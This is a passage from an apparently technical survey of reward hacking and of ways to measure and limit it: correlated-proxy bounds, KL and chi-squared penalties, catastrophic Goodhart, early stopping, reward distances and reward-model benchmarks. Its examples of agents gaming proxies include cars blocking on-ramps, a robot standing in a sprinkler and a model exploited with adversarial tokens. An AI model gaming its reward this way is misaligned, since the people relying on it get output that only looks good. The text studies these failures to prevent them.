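We can weight the distance by the optimised policy only after training, and the result can mislead even though this weighting seems more relevant. If the learned objective overrates everything the optimised policy does by the same amount, it correlates perfectly with the true objective under that policy, even though the overrating may be why optimisation led to that policy. We therefore need to measure how the average error changes between the policy before training and the optimised one, which requires samples from both. If half the samples come from each, the average error can change by at most twice the standard deviation of the error in the combined sample. But if we refit the objective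 to this sample and optimise it again, we get a new policy, for which that limit may not hold.

### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, weight states and actions by how often a reference policy visits them, and add a term for how far optimisation moves the policy away from that reference. They call a reward an r-correlated proxy if its correlation with the true reward, under this weighting, is r > 0. They define reward hacking as when a policy optimised for the proxy gets less true reward than the reference policy. In their traffic simulator, average speed is a good proxy for short commutes as long as cars drive as people do. But cars trained to maximise average speed block the motorway's on-ramps, so motorway traffic flows freely while the cars behind them wait indefinitely.

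To state the theorem, we measure each reward's rise above its average under the base policy, in units of its standard deviation under that policy. If the learned reward rises by g, then

true rise ≥ (g − √(1 − r²) · √χ²) / r,

where χ² is the chi-squared distance of the new policy's occupancy measure from the base policy's. The proof uses the pairing of standard deviation with chi-squared. Standardise both rewards, and let the error be the learned reward minus r times the true one. Its variance is 1 + r² − 2r² = 1 − r², so the shift can raise its average by at most √(1 − r²) · √χ². That average rises by g − r × (true rise), and rearranging gives the theorem.

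If the correlation r between the learned and true rewards is 0.9, √(1 − r²) is 0.44. If the new policy has a χ² of 1, the true reward must improve once the learned reward has risen by more than 0.44 standard deviations. If χ² is 100, the learned reward has to rise by more than 4.4 standard deviations to guarantee that.

The right-hand side is zero for the base policy itself, so a policy that maximises it can't be worse than the base policy. It may not be any better, though. In one of Laidlaw and colleagues' counterexamples, with r = 0.5, the base policy produces three outcomes equally often:

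| Outcome | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Learned reward | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The agent can choose between outcomes 1 and 2, but outcome 3 follows from a starting state where the agent's actions make no difference. Always choosing outcome 1 improves both rewards, but the learned reward rises by only 0.41 standard deviations, and the theorem requires more than 0.71. Half of the learned reward's variance comes from outcome 3, which no policy can make more or less likely.

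### Penalties in practice

Laidlaw and colleagues turned the bound into a training method that maximises the learned reward minus a multiple of √χ². To estimate χ², they trained a discriminator network to tell the new policy's behaviour from the base policy's. They compared χ² with KL, and penalties on occupancy measures with penalties on action distributions. Penalties on action distributions compare only the policies' action probabilities in the states that the new policy visits.

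The experiments used traffic and four other environments. One simulates lockdown decisions in a pandemic, with a proxy that omits political costs. Another simulates insulin treatment, with a proxy that favours saving money on insulin over the patient's health. In the language-model environment, a large reward model serves as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The last is a grid where a robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, from which all the tomatoes look watered. The table gives the median true reward over five random seeds at each method's best penalty strength.

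| | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Language model | Tomato grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL, occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | as for actions | 6.86 |
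| Chi-squared, occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | as for actions | 9.17 |

In glucose control, penalising distance between occupancy measures instead of action distributions matters far more than using chi-squared instead of KL. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step has almost the same action probabilities as the base policy, but the patient's glucose gradually drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty based on an f-divergence between action distributions can guarantee an improvement in every environment. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, action and occupancy penalties are the same, because the answer doesn't affect which prompt the chatbot sees. They differ once a model holds a longer conversation or uses tools.

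The language-model result is weak evidence for chi-squared over KL, because the gap between them is only 0.13 and the standard deviation across the KL runs is 0.27. By comparison, using a KL penalty instead of none gains 7.65. KL also does better than chi-squared in the pandemic environment when the penalty covers only which states the policy visits, scoring −10.24 against chi-squared's −10.68.

### The worst reward that fits the correlation

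Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every true reward that has correlation r with the learned one, and calculate exactly how badly a policy could do:

worst true rise = r·g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²).

Let θ be the angle whose cosine is r, and φ the angle whose cosine is g/√χ². θ measures how far apart the rewards are, and φ measures how far the shift in behaviour departs from the direction of the learned reward. The worst case is then √χ² · cos(θ + φ), so the true reward is certain to improve only if θ + φ is below 90°. The bound from *Correlated Proxies* is positive under the same condition, so the two results can differ only in the size of the gain they guarantee.

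In the four-outcome example, θ is 21.5° and moving everything to outcome 4 makes φ 76.9°. The true objective falls by 4.64 standard deviations, which is the largest fall possible for any learned objective with the same correlation.

Husain and colleagues proved a general duality between penalties on behaviour and worst-case changes to the reward, and Liu and colleagues' formula is one case of it. An adversary limited by correlation leads to a chi-squared penalty, while the length limit in *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* leads to a penalty on concentrated behaviour. For a KL penalty of weight ε, the adversary lowers each outcome's reward by ε times the logarithm of how many times likelier the policy has made it. All outcomes then have the same reward, so shifting the policy further would not increase its expected reward. With ε = 2, the penalised policy in the four-outcome example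 makes outcome 4 about 19 times as likely, so the adversary lowers that outcome's reward by 5.9, although the learned objective overrates it by 10.

For problems with many steps, Brekelmans and colleagues derive the adversary's changes from the values of the states as well as from the policy, and show that the two derivations agree at the optimum.

Liu and colleagues trained policies against their worst case and retested the method from *Correlated Proxies*. With language models, the reference policy scored 15.97, combining several reward models scored 16.12, Liu and colleagues' method scored 16.32, and the *Correlated Proxies* method scored 16.51. They didn't test a KL penalty, so these results don't settle whether chi-squared is better than KL.

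On the tomato grid, Liu and colleagues ran the older method with the penalty strength that its theorem prescribes, using nine assumed correlations from 0.1 to 0.9. The true reward always ended below 1, compared with 5.96 for the reference policy. When they chose the strength that gave the highest true reward, as the original experiments had done, the method scored 9.10. A developer can't choose it this way, because the true reward is unknown.

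The theorem rules out such a fall if training maximises the bound, so something must have gone wrong in practice. One likely cause is that the original method undertrained its discriminator, as Liu and colleagues found. The failed policies also spent between 0.15% and 3.2% of their time on state–action pairs that didn't appear in the reference policy's samples. If the reference policy never visits these pairs, the theorem doesn't apply. The new method avoided the collapse only for assumed correlations between 0.2 and 0.6.

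Liu and colleagues also calculated the worst case for their trained policies at the correlations they had assumed, and it was negative for every policy in every environment. In the traffic environment, even the most robust policy could have ended up 268 standard deviations below the reference. Yet nearly all the policies beat the reference on the true reward, so the real errors must have been much milder than the assumed correlations allowed.

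### Rare, extreme errors under a KL penalty

Most of the theory for language models uses KL, which controls an error only if its exponential moments are finite. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out what can happen when they are not. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if its chance of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose we move a probability of 10/t to outcomes whose learned reward is above t. The average learned reward then rises by about 10 or more, however large t is. The distance this requires depends on how common such scores are under the reference policy:

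| t | Probability moved | KL if P(reward > t) = e^(−t) | KL if P(reward > t) = 1/t³ | Chi-squared if P(reward > t) = 1/t³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 9.9 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10.0 | 0.0003 | 100,000,000 |

With the heavy tail, the KL needed for the same gain goes to zero, so a policy can reach any average learned reward with an arbitrarily small KL from the reference. If the high scores are errors, the true reward barely improves, because the policy nearly always behaves as before. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Limiting chi-squared prevents this here, because a reward with this tail has a finite variance.

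They also prove that if the true reward and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty makes the true reward grow without limit.

Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues think it fails in practice. In the four-outcome example, the error is bounded but falls on the worst outcome, so lowering the KL penalty's weight from 2 to 1 turns a gain in the true average into a loss. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar example where optimisation under a KL penalty lowers the rate of acceptable answers, although the reward looked predictive in training. Without independence, light tails are enough only if the penalty keeps the policy close to the reference.

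Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found no clear sign of them. They scored random token sequences and text written by a language model, then searched for sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the best sequence they found 1% of the time would add 0.026 to the average reward and 13.35 to the KL divergence. They also point out that their theorem shows only that low-KL policies exist, and that training may not find them.

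Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, used an attack to produce heavy tails. They trained a language model whose raw token numbers went straight into a reward model, which can give very high scores to meaningless text. Under a KL penalty, the score from a second reward model rose, then fell. It levelled off instead under penalties based on Rényi divergence of orders 2 and 4, the first of which equals log(1 + χ²). The pattern was similar when they raised an ordinary learned reward to the 6th, 8th or 10th power to make its tails heavier.

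These runs all used the same penalty weight, which favours the Rényi penalties. Rényi divergence never decreases with its order, and KL is its limit at order 1. The higher orders therefore penalised the same shift at least as much as KL did, so a stronger KL penalty might have prevented some of the decline.

Zhang and colleagues' theory does not depend on this comparison. They prove that for rewards whose tails shrink like exp(−t^θ), including heavy tails (θ < 1), bounding the Rényi divergence of any order above 1 also bounds how much the learned reward can rise. Best-of-n can raise the learned reward by at most the order of (log n)^(1/θ). For KL penalties, *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves guarantees with light-tailed noise but leaves the case of heavy-tailed errors open.

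A bounded learned reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. Suppose the reward is 1 for answers that pass a check and 0 for the rest. The analysis in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) implies that, with a KL penalty of weight ε, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of passing by e^(1/ε) on every prompt. The probability of an incorrect answer that passes rises by no larger a factor than that of a correct one.

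*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) objects to relying on KL at all, because the penalty limits the damage from a faulty reward without correcting the reward. It also cites recent large-scale training that succeeded with rule-based rewards and no KL penalty. That approach is reasonable where rules can check an answer reliably, but it doesn't help with tasks without such rules.

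### Coverage

Coverage, which equals 1 + χ², also explains why drawing more answers can eventually make the result worse. For best-of-n, Huang and colleagues construct a case in which the loss is at least 0.17 · √(n × mean squared error). The reward model must therefore become more accurate as n increases to keep this bound from growing, even if the original model's answers don't change.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) describes the accepted standard for training on a fixed set of comparisons, which is that the amount of data a method needs should depend only on the coverage of the policy we want to match. But the amount that direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs depends on the coverage of all policies, including bad ones. In the four-outcome example, the coverage is 1/0.299 = 3.3 for the best policy,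 which always chooses outcome 3, and 1,000 for a policy that always chooses outcome 4.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) meets this standard with a version of DPO based on chi-squared. Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy multiplies each outcome's probability by an exponential of its reward. Under a chi-squared penalty alone, the multiplier is zero below some threshold and grows only linearly with reward above it, so an outcome whose reward is greatly overestimated gains much less probability. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) uses a weighted sum of the two penalties.

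For small shifts, KL and chi-squared are nearly proportional, so replacing one with the other mostly changes the penalty's strength. This may partly explain why the two penalties did about equally well in the language-model test.

The guarantee for the chi-squared method assumes that a single score explains people's preferences, as in the Bradley–Terry model. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* also proves that no method can meet the standard when preferences are general and may run in cycles, even if the learner knows that one of just two preference models is correct.

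### Stopping early

We can also stop optimising before the shift does harm, instead of penalising it. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, base a stopping rule on the angle between two rewards. They first project each reward onto the directions in which policies can differ, which makes the angle a STARC distance. They optimised proxies at varying angles from the true reward in thousands of small environments, including grids, trees and random transitions. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward ended below its earlier peak, so stopping earlier would have helped.

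The occupancy measures of all policies fill a region with flat sides. An optimiser that always takes the steepest path starts by moving straight along the learned reward, then turns to move along a side of the region when it reaches one. If the true reward is at an angle of at most θ from the learned reward, and the current step is at an angle φ from the learned reward, the true reward must rise as long as θ + φ is below 90°. This is the same condition as in the worst case for correlated rewards, except that the angles here weight all states and actions equally instead of by the reference policy.

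In the two-state example, R is 63° from the arrival reward, which pays only for moving from x to y. An agent that stays or goes at random has a value of 1 under R. Training on the arrival reward raises this value to 1.29, because the agent gains more by leaving x than it loses by leaving y. At that point the agent always leaves x, so it can only increase the arrival reward by leaving y more often. The direction of that change is 60° from the arrival reward. The two angles add up to more than 90°, so the rule stops the training. Without the rule, the value under R would fall back to 1.

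The best policy under R is worth 2, so the rule avoids the fall but leaves the agent far from the optimum. In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, early stopping prevented every such fall but gave up 10% to 44% of the reward on average. The rule also requires an upper limit on the angle between the learned reward and the true one, which nobody can query. If we set the limit below the actual angle, the guarantee no longer holds. If the limit is 90° or more, the rule doesn't allow even the first step.

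## Do these distances predict how trained policies behave?

Early stopping requires a limit on how far the learned reward is from the true one. In simulated control tasks, researchers know the true reward, so they can measure this distance, train a policy on the learned reward, and see whether the distance predicted how the policy behaves.

### EPIC in a maze

Gleave and colleagues first checked that EPIC, when estimated from samples, is close to zero for equivalent rewards. In their simplest task, a point moves along a line towards the origin. One reward is 1 near the origin, and another adds potential shaping to it. The estimated EPIC distance between them was below 0.001, while the two alternatives, NPEC and episode return correlation (ERC), gave 0.58 and 0.56. NPEC should also be zero here, but the search it relies on was inaccurate. NPEC was also slow, taking 31 hours for the whole set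 of comparisons, while EPIC took under two hours and a rougher version of EPIC took 17 seconds.

In the main test, a point has to get round a wall in a maze to reach a goal. Gleave and colleagues learned rewards by four methods, using synthetic data generated from the true reward. Two of the methods were versions of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which infers a reward from demonstrations by training a reward and a policy together. They then trained new policies on each learned reward, in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. They also designed a reward called Mirage to make the distances fail. It equals the true reward everywhere except near a false goal, where it is higher than at the real goal. Both goals are across the wall from the starting point, but the false one is not close to the best path to the real one.

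The table gives each reward's EPIC distance from the true reward, for transitions collected by a random policy, an expert and a mixture of the two. The last two columns give the average true return of the new policies, where higher is better.

| Reward | Random | Expert | Mixture | Return, original maze | Return, new maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
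| Regression on reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preference comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | < 0.001 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

EPIC ranks the four learned rewards in the same order under all three coverage distributions, and no reward's distance changes by as much as a factor of two. The alternative distances depend much more on the coverage distribution. Under NPEC, the states-only AIRL reward is 96 times as far from the truth as the preference reward with random coverage, but only twice as far with expert coverage. Under EPIC, the same ratio changes from about 8 to 5.

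With random or expert coverage, Mirage measures closer to the true reward than any learned reward does, yet it trains some of the worst policies. Neither coverage policy visits the false goal often enough for the error to affect the average. A mixture of the two does reach it, because the expert half gets round the wall and the random half then wanders to the false goal. Gleave and colleagues could check that the mixture worked because they had put the error there, but someone evaluating an unfamiliar reward would not know where to look.

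EPIC separates the good learned rewards from the bad ones, including in the new maze. But the rewards fall into two groups that are far apart, so this is an easy test. Within the good group, the distance does not predict which reward produces better policies. The preference reward is about twice as far from the truth as the regression reward, but its policies did better in the new maze. The policies from both rewards even beat those trained on the true reward, so differences of this size are probably due to chance in training.

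### 223 distances in random environments

Skalse and colleagues ran a much larger test, in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. They calculated how strongly each of 223 distances correlated with regret across 49,152 pairs of random rewards.

| Canonicalisation | Norm for normalising | Norm for measuring | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | Euclidean | Euclidean | 0.778 |
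| DARD | Euclidean | Euclidean | 0.782 |
| STARC (VAL) | Euclidean | Euclidean | 0.856 |
| STARC (VAL) | Sum of absolute values | Sum of absolute values | 0.873 |
| EPIC | Largest entry, weighted | Largest entry, unweighted | 0.052 |

With the same pair of norms, value-adjusted levelling (VAL) beat EPIC's canonicalisation in 40 of 42 cases. The improvement seems larger than Nyanhongo and colleagues suggest when they call it marginal. Raising the correlation from 0.778 to 0.856 reduces the unexplained variance in regret from 39% to 27%.

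DARD did barely better than EPIC. Wulfe and colleagues had concluded from their own experiments that DARD reliably predicts policy performance, even for learned rewards, as long as the dynamics stay similar between evaluation and use. The random environments may not suit DARD, because their neighbouring states, unlike those of a robot arm, are not similar to each other.

The last row of the table is the most useful for choosing a distance. The norms are equivalent, but equivalence only limits the ratio between them. A reward in these environments has 32 × 4 × 32 = 4,096 entries, so its Euclidean length can be anything from 1 to 64 times its largest entry. If that ratio varies between pairs of rewards, two equivalent distances can rank the pairs quite differently.

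Mixing weighted and unweighted norms makes this worse. The weighted norm multiplies each entry by its transition's probability, so impossible transitions don't affect it. EPIC's canonicalisation leaves arbitrary rewards on those transitions, and the unweighted norm counts them in full. This is probably why the correlation fell to 0.052. VAL leaves no arbitrary rewards on them because it gives every next state of an action the same value. Skalse and colleagues also found that a version of VAL that removes only shaping could do as well as the full version if the norms were weighted.

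So the equivalence theorem can't replace a test like this one, but the test has limits too. It measures only regret between optimal policies, while the theorem covers any two policies, so even a distance equal to worst-case regret might not correlate perfectly. It also uses random rewards, whereas a learned reward tends to be accurate where there were data and wrong elsewhere. Finally, a correlation over the whole range of distances may not hold for small distances, which matter most when deciding whether a learned reward is good enough.

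### A distance of 0.9 between equivalent rewards

Skalse and colleagues also tried a STARC distance on Reacher, the simulated robot arm, where they had to estimate it by sampling. They compared the true reward with four others. This version runs from 0 to 2 because it is not halved, and unrelated rewards are √2 ≈ 1.41 apart.

| Compared with the true reward | Estimated distance |
|---|---|
| The same reward with random shaping | 0.897 |
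| A reward with a second, less valuable target | 1.257 |
| A random reward | 1.378 |
| The true reward with its sign reversed | 1.706 |

The distances are in the expected order, but the first should be 0. Skalse and colleagues think this is probably because the estimate adds up absolute differences, so noise can only increase the total. That can't be the whole explanation, because the last distance should be 2 and its estimate is too low. Noise in the two canonical rewards makes them look less related than they are, whether they agree or disagree, and this pulls every estimate towards 1.41. The estimates in the first and last rows correspond to correlations of 0.60 and −0.46, instead of 1 and −1.

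The obvious estimate of total variation has a similar problem, since it is 1 even when both samples come from the same continuous distribution. In both cases, the estimate counts differences between samples as differences between the things sampled. More data does not improve the total variation estimate, but it should reduce the bias in Reacher to the extent that noise causes that bias.

Until then, the number can't be interpreted on its own. An evaluator who got 0.9 for a learned reward in Reacher could not tell that reward from a perfect one. Estimating the distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it, as Skalse and colleagues did, provides a useful baseline.

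### Sparse samples

Nyanhongo and colleagues tested SRRD, their distance for data with many missing transitions, in seven settings. These included a grid, the video games StarCraft II and Montezuma's Revenge, and MIMIC-IV, a set of hospital records. In the simpler settings they controlled the conditions, for instance by using nonlinear rewards or restricting the possible moves.

The last experiment tested each distance by using it to classify rewards inferred from agents' behaviour according to their nearest neighbours. SRRD did better than the older distances, placing rewards from the same agent closer together and rewards from different agents further apart.

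This is good evidence that SRRD handles missing data better. However, recognising which agent a reward came from is a different task from predicting how a new policy trained on that reward will behave. If two agents differ in some harmless habit, a distance could separate them well and still be of little use for predicting regret.

### Good policies from different rewards

The clearest negative result comes from an October 2026 study, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*. In iterative reward design, a language model writes several reward functions as code, a program trains a policy on each, and the language model revises the best one using the results. The study measured the EPIC distance from each round's best reward to the reference reward supplied with the task. It covered four design methods, with ten runs of five rounds each, on ten robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark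 and four movement tasks from the MuJoCo simulator.

The designed rewards were much closer to the reference than random rewards were. On the robot-arm tasks, the distances were about 0.2 for three methods and 0.3 for the fourth, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. On the movement tasks, they were between 0.3 and 0.45, compared with 0.74 for random rewards.

But revising the rewards did not generally bring them closer. Between the first and last rounds, the distance fell significantly in only one of the 40 combinations of method and robot-arm task, and rose in ten. Distance also did not predict how well the policies did. If closer rewards trained better policies, the rank correlation between EPIC distance and benchmark score would be clearly negative, but it was −0.08 on the robot-arm tasks and +0.08 on the movement tasks. On individual tasks, it reached −0.4 and +0.4.

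Part of the explanation is how the study applied the distance. It included only the best reward from each round. In one round of a button-pressing task, for example, eight rewards led to success rates from 0% to 89%, and only the one with 89% was kept. This removed the bad rewards, which EPIC had been good at detecting in the maze. The remaining distances, 0.2 to 0.45, mostly fall between those of the two groups in the maze, a range in which EPIC was never tested. The standard methods also scored near the maximum on most of the robot-arm tasks, so the ranks of those scores carry little information. Finally, the transitions came from competent policies, and that kind of coverage hid the error in Mirage.

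The reference rewards are also part of the reason, because they differ from what the benchmark measures. On the robot-arm tasks, the score is the share of attempts that succeed, but the reference reward also gives credit for reaching and grasping. On most of the movement tasks, the score is a physical quantity such as distance travelled, while the reference reward subtracts a penalty for effort. A reward can therefore move away from the reference and closer to the score.

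Reference rewards can also be poor guides to what people want. In a separate benchmark with a simulated humanoid, nine of 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward for walking or crawling, and the two raters found all nine unnatural. Scripted policies that hopped backwards or rocked in place earned about as much. The distance measurements did not cover these tasks, so these results can't explain the correlations, but they are a reason not to treat a reference reward as the true objective.

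I think the result is mostly evidence against the idea that a good policy needs one particular reward. A designer may care only about how often a robot picks up an object, yet train it with a reward for moving the gripper closer, touching the object and lifting it. The study cites a 2009 paper by Singh and colleagues that distinguishes between the reward an agent learns from and the "fitness" the designer uses to judge it. With limited training, the reward that leads to the highest fitness may be quite different from the fitness itself. EPIC removes the effect of shaping, but many other helpful changes to the reward still increase the distance.

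This does not contradict the theory. A small enough distance guarantees low regret, but a large one means only that the rewards disagree about some policies, which training may never reach. Still, EPIC distance to a reference is not a useful guide for choosing among rewards that already work fairly well. A fairer test would include the rejected rewards and use broader coverage.

### Comparing rankings instead

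The trajectory alignment coefficient needs no reference reward, only a person's ranking of recorded behaviours. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* defines it as Kendall's tau-b, a standard measure of agreement between rankings:

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only for the person. The result ranges from −1 to 1.

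For example, suppose a reward gives 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A 90% chance of a safe drive with a 10% chance of a crash then has an expected reward of 4, so it ranks above staying parked, but most people would rather stay parked. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

A user study in the same paper tested whether the coefficient helps people choose rewards. Eleven practitioners repeatedly chose between two rewards for a small grid game about finding food and water. They picked the one that trained better policies 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% with it. However, the "expert" ranking in this study came from the same measure that later scored the policies, and a real expert's ranking would not match that measure so exactly.

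Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, set a harder task that used a person's judgements as the standard. Eleven practitioners each tuned eight weights in a reward for landing a spacecraft. Everyone could see the total reward of every recorded landing, and six also saw the coefficient. Policies trained on those six people's rewards landed on the target 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five (one-sided p = 0.042). The standard error in the second group was also 20 percentage points, as it would be if one person's reward always worked and the other four never did. The benefit is therefore plausible, but one more success in that group could have changed the result.

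Muslimani and colleagues then trained rewards to maximise a smooth version of the coefficient. In Hopper, where a simulated one-legged robot learns to hop, policies trained on these rewards earned 1,011 on average. Policies trained on rewards learned with the usual preference loss earned 991, and those trained on the simulator's reward earned 2,540. The shortfall may be partly because people judged the hopping by standards that differ from the simulator's reward. Still, training a reward to agree with thousands of human comparisons did not make it a good substitute for the simulator's reward.

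Like EPIC, the coefficient depends on which behaviours it covers. In the four-outcome example from earlier, the learned objective gets all three pairs involving outcome 4 wrong and the other three right, so the coefficient is 0 if we rank each outcome once. But if we draw 12 outcomes from the reference distribution, there is a 98.8% chance that we miss outcome 4, in which case the coefficient is 1. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* therefore recommends collecting behaviours from agents partly trained on different rewards. In its grid game, coefficients from 12 such behaviours closely tracked those from 1,200.

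*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* uses 500 behaviours per environment, all from policies being trained on the true reward. It argues that ranking all of them is more informative than considering only the best one found. This holds for the behaviours in the set, but a policy trained on the learned reward may behave in ways that no policy trained on the true reward would.

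### Training again from scratch

We can test whether these distances predict a policy's behavior by fixing the learned reward and training a new policy on it. Many studies instead report the performance of the policy that trained alongside the reward, which can be misleading. In Gleave and colleagues' maze, the policies that AIRL trained together with its rewards had returns of −5.4 and −5.1, almost as good as an expert's. New policies trained on the finished rewards had returns of −27.3 and −30.7. The EPIC distances of 0.4 to 0.9 correctly indicated that these rewards were bad.

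McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, studied such failures in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They learned rewards from 2,000 synthetic comparisons of short clips of a policy that was improving at the same time. Training this policy more between rounds raised its own return but lowered the return of new policies trained on the finished reward. McKinney and colleagues suggest that a better policy produces mostly good clips, so the reward model is trained on few examples of the poor behaviour that a new policy starts with.

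The cause was different in a grid with two rooms. The first policy stayed in one room, and the reward model gave some states in the other room high rewards by accident. Some new policies went there and earned almost nothing. Averaging five reward models reduced these accidental high rewards, and every new policy then did at least as well as the first one. The first policy's performance hardly changed, so evaluating only that policy would have missed the improvement.

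McKinney and colleagues also measured EPIC distances in a simpler grid with a single goal. After 400,000 training steps, the learned reward's distance from the true reward began to rise, but new policies did not get noticeably worse, because many different rewards lead to the same route in such a small grid. The reason can't be that the more distant rewards were easier to learn from, since they calculated the policies directly from the reward instead of training them by trial and error.

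Retraining can also miss problems, because the result depends on how long the new policy trains. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) used human-style feedback to correct faulty rewards, then trained new policies on the corrected rewards. The new policies were close to optimal in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and insulin treatment, but the insulin policy got worse when trained for much longer. The paper recommends training new policies for the same number of steps as during the repair. This is sensible advice for using that reward, but passing the test at one training length does not show that the reward is safe to optimise further.

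## What follows for evaluating the reward models of language models?

Testing a finished reward by training a new policy on it takes a lot of compute when the policy is a large language model, so developers mostly rely on tests that need less. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that most benchmarks measure accuracy, meaning how often the reward model ranks the better answer first. Others measure how well its scores correlate with people's, or grade the answers it ranks as the best of n. All these tests compare a learned objective with a stand-in for the true one, so we can ask the same questions about them as about the distances: what they ignore, which distribution they depend on and what they can bound.

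### Accuracy as a distance between rankings

Pairwise accuracy is the share of answer pairs, each responding to a single prompt, in which the reward model prefers the answer that people marked as better. The share it gets wrong is a pseudometric. It is symmetric, and it obeys the triangle inequality because if two objectives order a pair differently, any third must disagree with at least one of them about that pair.

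This distance depends only on order, so any increasing rescaling of a reward model's scores leaves its accuracy unchanged. The Kolmogorov metric also depends only on order for distributions on a line. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to all values up to some threshold. For the bus and the train it is 0.2, and it would still be 0.2 if late arrivals were 300 minutes late instead of 30, while Wasserstein-1 would rise from 8 minutes to 62.

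Knowing the order of answers is enough if we only want the better of two. But a policy is a gamble over many answers, and its value depends on how much better some are than others. If arriving early, on time and late have utilities of 10, 8 and 0, then being on time for certain is better than an even chance of being early or late, which has an expected utility of 5. If we lower the 8 to 1, the order of the outcomes stays the same, but the gamble becomes the better choice.

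Accuracy also gives little weight to rare errors, however large. In the four-outcome example, the learned objective V correctly orders 99.7% of the untied pairs from the reference distribution, but it ranks the worst outcome first.

Accuracy can still bound the loss from mild optimisation. Let e be the error rate on pairs drawn from the model whose answers we will choose between. If we draw two answers and keep V's favourite, we lose something only when V orders the pair wrongly, and then at most the range of U. With n answers there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and V's favourite can be worse than the truly best answer only if V orders those two wrongly. The loss compared with a perfect choice is therefore at most

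e × n(n − 1)/2 × the range of U.

In the example, e is 0.002 and the range is 5, so the bound is 0.01 for two draws and 0.45 for ten. With 33 or more draws, the bound is uninformative because it exceeds the range.

The bound also fails if the pairs come from somewhere else, as benchmark pairs usually do. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts with answers from 20 language models and some human writers. For most prompts, the reward model has to rank one good answer above three bad ones, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. A model that ranks 90% of these good–bad pairs correctly can score anywhere from 70% to 90%, depending on whether its mistakes fall on different prompts or the same ones. Only a small part of the benchmark tests margins, using questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. It checks whether the gap in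 reward between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones.

### Correlation and the constant for each prompt

Correlation with human scores reflects the size of the differences between answers' scores, and is unaffected only by a positive scale factor and an added constant. As we saw, it corresponds to the chi-squared divergence, so it can bound the loss from a limited shift away from the answers people rated.

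But the constant can differ between prompts, and as we saw, such constants affect neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy. If we pool answers to different prompts, the constants can dominate the correlation. Here are two reward models scoring two answers to an easy prompt and two to a hard one:

| | Easy, 1st | Easy, 2nd | Hard, 1st | Hard, 2nd | Pooled correlation | Within prompts |
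|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human score | 9 | 8 | 3 | 2 | | |
| Model A | 8 | 9 | 2 | 3 | 0.95 | −1 |
| Model B | 3 | 2 | 9 | 8 | −0.95 | 1 |

Model A prefers the worse answer every time, and Model B is perfect. To get the right result, we subtract each prompt's average from the human scores, and do the same for the model's scores, before correlating them. This is the simplest form of the canonicalisation step in the reward distances, since the prompt is the starting state and a constant added to all its scores is a potential.

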